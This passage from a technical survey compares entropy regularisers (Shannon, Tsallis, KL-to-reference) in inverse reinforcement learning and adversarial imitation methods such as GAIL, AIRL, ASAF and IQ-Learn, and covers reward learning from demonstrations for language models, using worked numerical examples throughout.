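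Jeon and colleagues argue that each update moves the policy towards the expert while a second term keeps it near the previous policy. Their formula omits the divergence between the new and old state-action frequencies, which enters with the opposite sign. The formula as written would take AIRL's random learner to 75% in one update, whereas the objective they optimise takes it to 90%.

The first experiment used a single choice among four actions. The first expert chose them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the second with 0, 0, 1/3 and 2/3. An ordinary network recovered t for the first expert under all five regularisers tested. For the second expert, it got the two unused actions wrong, because by the end of training neither the expert nor the learner supplied samples of them. A second network, which outputs action probabilities and computes t from them, succeeded. But under Tsallis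 entropy, any lower reward for an unused action would explain the expert equally well, so this network's values for the unused actions are as much a convention as a fact about the expert.

In the second experiment, an agent could move in eight directions on a plane, and the expert headed for one of three targets chosen at random. From 1,000 demonstrations, both networks produced good imitators. New agents trained from scratch on the probability-based network's rewards came closer to the expert than those trained on the other network's rewards. Regulariser weights of 5 and 10 gave better rewards than the weight of 1 that AIRL uses.

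With 100 demonstrations, the method reached the expert's return on three of four simulated bodies and fell short on the fourth, Ant. How closely the learned policies matched the expert's varied widely, which the returns did not show. A Tsallis regulariser usually gave the closest match and Shannon entropy the worst, even under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that corresponds to Shannon entropy. The advantage therefore probably comes from easier optimisation, and we can't take it as evidence that the experts followed the Tsallis model. New agents trained on these learned rewards did not properly approach the expert, so the claim about reward learning has experimental support only for tasks with a few discrete actions.

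### Experts who never take some actions

Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, had already put Tsallis entropy into GAIL. Their complaint about the soft-optimal expert was that it gives some probability to every action, and that with many actions this wasted probability adds up. Their model expert maximises reward plus α times

W(π) = ½ E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ( 1 − π(A_t|S_t) ) ]

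and chooses actions with probability

π(a|s) = max( Q(s,a)/α − τ(s), 0 )

where the threshold τ(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. With two actions whose values differ by Δ, the better one gets ½(1 + Δ/α) while Δ is below α, and probability 1 from there on. The 90/10 expert must therefore have a gap of 0.8α.

Under the Tsallis model, a finite gap of α or more can explain a deterministic expert. With the earlier penalty on large rewards, the Shannon model's gap grew from 1.63 to 5.25 as n/k rose from 10 to 1,000, while the Tsallis model's gap at α = 1 stayed at exactly 1. It stayed constant because it is a lower bound, so an unused action worth 1 less still looks the same as one worth 110 less.

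The drawback is that Tsallis entropy gives terrible actions zero probability, whereas Shannon entropy only makes them improbable. If an expert takes such an action by mistake even once in a thousand choices, the inferred gap in value between it and the best action must be below α, however bad the mistake was.

These models predict different choices among the three rooms from earlier when the reward depends only on the state. Suppose an expert picks A over B and B over C nine times in ten. Under the Tsallis model, the gaps between A and B and between B and C are each 0.8α, so the gap between A and C is 1.6α and the expert never picks C over A. The soft-optimal expert picks C over A once in 82 visits, and the expert who slips regardless of the stakes does so once in ten. It would take about 245 visits to have a 95% chance of seeing the soft-optimal expert choose C at least once.

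The two models also differ in the bonus they give a state for having several equally good actions. With n such actions, Shannon entropy adds α ln n to the state's value, which grows without limit, while Tsallis entropy adds (α/2)(1 − 1/n), which stays below α/2. For the hall with four identical items at α = 1, the bonus is 1.39 under Shannon entropy and 0.375 under Tsallis entropy.

Lee and colleagues prove that W is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so GAIL's derivation still holds. They also prove that their policy has the best worst-case Brier score, a squared measure of prediction error, just as the Shannon-entropy policy has the best worst-case log loss. Their learner minimises GAIL's classifier term minus αW(π), so it shares GAIL's bias towards randomness. At α = 1 it would imitate the 90/10 expert with a 74/26 split, compared with 65/35 under Shannon entropy.

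The main test compared learners whose policies mixed several bell-shaped action distributions. An agent moving on a flat plane could go to any of four attractive points while avoiding four repulsive ones. From 300 demonstrations, the Tsallis learner reached all four points by the end of training, while the Shannon learner stopped reaching some of them, although both earned similar returns. One practical reason for the difference in coverage is that Tsallis entropy has an exact formula for such mixtures and rewards spreading them out, whereas Shannon entropy needs an approximation. The expert also came from an algorithm that maximises reward plus Tsallis entropy, so it fitted the new model by construction.

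The Tsallis learner had the highest returns on three of four simulated bodies, over three runs each, with experts trained by TRPO. The Shannon learner with a mixture policy was usually close behind, so part of the improvement over ordinary GAIL comes from the mixture.

### Training the policy inside the discriminator

If the best AIRL discriminator contains the expert's policy, we might as well train that policy directly. Barde, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, use the discriminator

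D(τ) = Π_t π̃(a_t|s_t) / ( Π_t π̃(a_t|s_t) + Π_t π_G(a_t|s_t) )

where π_G is the policy that produced the learner's samples and π̃ is the only part that trains. Its optimum reproduces the expert's action probabilities whatever π_G is. The algorithm, called ASAF, then copies π̃ into π_G and collects new samples. It needs no reinforcement learning step and no separate reward network. Since it never replaces the product of action probabilities with exp(reward), it also avoids the optimistic agent in random environments.

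Barde and colleagues present π̃ as a maximum-entropy policy, exp(Q_soft − V_soft), arguing that the expert must have this form to solve the maximum-entropy problem. With discrete actions this assumes almost nothing, because any policy with positive probabilities can be written this way for some Q. Their proof does not require the expert to be soft-optimal. With continuous actions they use a single bell-shaped distribution, which does restrict the policy, but this restriction is unrelated to rationality.

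Training on whole trajectories worked poorly when episodes were long or varied greatly in length, so the paper also trains on short windows and single steps. The single-step version has AIRL's form, except that exp(f) must sum to one over the actions in each state. As a result, f cannot absorb differences in how often the learner and expert visit a state, and those differences distort π̃ instead. For example, if the expert visits a state twice as often as a learner that chooses actions at random, the best π̃ for the 90/10 expert is about 87/13. The distortion disappears when the learner and expert visit the state equally often.

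On simulated bodies with 25 demonstrations, the windowed and single-step versions of ASAF learned more reliably than GAIL. In Pommerman, a game in which players trap each other with bombs, all versions of ASAF beat GAIL and AIRL from 150 demonstrations, but so did behavioural cloning. Barde and colleagues leave learning robust rewards to future work. ASAF can be trained without the entropy assumption, but interpreting the log π_E it learns as a soft advantage still requires that assumption.

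### One function for policy and reward

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, remove the adversary by another route. At temperature 1, a single function Q determines both the soft-optimal policy, proportional to exp(Q), and the reward that it is optimal for:

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[ V(s′) ], with V(s) = log Σ_a exp( Q(s,a) )

They therefore search over Q alone, maximising

E_{ρ_E}[ φ(r_Q) ] − (1 − γ) E[ V(S_0) ]

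where φ is a concave function that discourages extreme rewards. If φ(r) is simply r, this is the causal log-likelihood from the first section. So inverse soft Q-learning is maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a penalty on the reward. With discrete actions, the objective is concave in Q and has no opposing player to cause oscillation.

This method makes the entropy assumption explicitly, and its penalty makes the assumption affect the result. With φ(r) = r − r²/4, one version of the paper's squared penalty, the method would copy the 90/10 expert as 83/17 and infer a gap of 1.58. The penalty favours small rewards, and a soft-optimal agent with a small reward is more random than this expert. A weaker penalty or less weight on entropy reduces the error. Garg and colleagues report that the entropy weight needed tuning.

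Garg and colleagues report strong imitation results. Given one demonstration of a running humanoid, their learner reached a return of 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On Hopper, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, but correlation ignores scale, so we can't use it to check whether the temperature was right. Garg and colleagues also caution that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so we can't simply reuse them elsewhere.

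### Departing from a reference policy

The entropy bonus pulls a policy towards choosing uniformly at random. We can replace it, as Zhou and colleagues did in GAIL, with a penalty of β_KL times KL(π ‖ π_ref) for departing from a reference policy π_ref. For a single decision, the calculation that gave the soft-optimal policy now gives

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp( r(a)/β_KL )

and the formula of Jeon and colleagues gives r = β_KL log( π_E/π_ref ). In longer tasks Q replaces r in the first expression. The expert's habits now come from the reference, and only departures from it count as preferences.

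The inferred preference can therefore have either sign. If the reference is 50/50, the 90/10 expert prefers the first action by 2.20β_KL. If the reference is also 90/10, the expert has no preference. If the reference is 99/1, the expert prefers the second action by 2.40β_KL, since it takes that action ten times as often as the reference does.

For language, a pretrained model is a more sensible starting point than uniform randomness. A person who writes grammatical English is hardly giving up entropy over all possible strings of words for the sake of grammar. The pretrained model already produces grammatical text, so the reward has to explain only what the demonstrations add. But the model also has tendencies of its own, and there is no reason to expect a human author to start from them and incur a penalty at a fixed rate for every departure.

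### Language models that learn from demonstrations

Many language tasks have no answer that a program can check, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out, so several groups now learn rewards from examples. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, train one language model as a judge that separates reference answers from generated ones. The judge's probability D is the only reward for a second model, which also pays a Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from its initial state. The judge sees the final answer without the reasoning that led to it. They compared this method, RAL, with training on an exact checker and with supervised copying of the reference answers:

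| Task | KL weight in RAL | RAL | Exact checker | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.02 | 0.949 | 0.938 | 0.005 |
| Arithmetic puzzles written as code | 0.005 | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.449 |
| Molecular formulas from structures | 0.005 | 0.816 | 0.679 | 0.945 |

The figures are for the largest judge in each task. RAL also trained for longer than the method with the checker, and its lead in the first two tasks is within the margin of error. Plain copying did best on the third. In an open-ended task, the model wrote abstracts for medical research grants from their titles. Biomedical researchers shown a real and a generated abstract mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, compared with 44% before this training and 21–37% for the other companies' leading models.

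With its KL term, RAL is in the same position as GAIL with an entropy weight. When the model's answers match the expert's, D is 1/2 for all of them and only the pull towards the initial model remains. For the 90/10 expert, with a weight of 0.02 and an initial policy of 50/50, the method settles at about 88%. The actual strength of the pull is harder to state, because the training algorithm divides rewards by their spread among the answers to the same prompt. If the penalty enters the loss separately, as it usually does in this algorithm, a spread of 0.1 turns a weight of 0.02 into 0.002 on the judge's original scale, and the implied β_KL varies from prompt to prompt with the spread.

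The multiplication task has one correct answer, so its demonstrator is deterministic, and AIRL's log-odds reward would grow without limit as the discriminator's output D approached 1. Bou and colleagues chose D itself as the reward for stability, since it stays between 0 and 1. They use it to train the model and do not claim that it measures what the people who wrote the references wanted.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want a reward they can reuse. Their method, R-AIRL, scores each token of a chain of reasoning with a classifier's log-odds. Unlike AIRL's classifier, this one doesn't contain the policy's density, and their stated objective has no entropy or KL term. The method assumes that the expert is approximately optimal. The classifier's positive examples also include learner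 samples that reach the expert's final answer, and its negative examples also include deliberately corrupted expert reasoning. The reward therefore depends on the assumption that agreement on the answer indicates good reasoning, and it is no longer linked to log π_E.

R-AIRL beat supervised copying in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, using the best of three reward spacings for each combination. On school mathematics problems, one model solved 85.8% with a single score at the end of each solution, 38.4% with a score at every token, and 70.1% with supervised copying. The reward also improved the choice among sampled answers by up to 17.4 percentage points, which is better evidence that the reward is useful than the policy's accuracy.

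*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a single language model both to answer questions, as the policy, and to compare an expert's answer with the policy's, as the critic. The model learns to reason before responding in both roles, and the critic can also declare a tie. According to Bou and colleagues, the method's reported accuracy stays below that of training with an exact checker. Such a comparison shows which answer looks more like the expert's, but not how much the expert would give up to have that answer.

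*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a learned reward lets a model depart from the demonstrations while still following the intent behind them. The choice of regulariser matters most when the model does this. Every regulariser in the first table can explain the 90/10 expert perfectly on the demonstrations, but away from them, gaps of 0.80 and 2.20 lead to different decisions once another penalty is included.

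### One fixed rule for another

When the reward is unrestricted, the regularisers all fit any expert who gives every action some probability, so we can't choose among them by how well they fit. Restricting the reward, as in the three rooms, can rule some of them out. Even then, a tiny change in the expert's policy can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove this for every continuous model, including those built on Tsallis entropy and reference policies.

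None of these options recovers what a person wants when a systematic bias keeps them from acting on it. Suppose again that someone who wants to go to bed resolves every evening to watch one episode but always watches three. Under Shannon entropy, the inferred reward must favor three episodes infinitely, and under Tsallis entropy, by at least α. A reference policy cloned from the same person's earlier evenings implies no preference at all.
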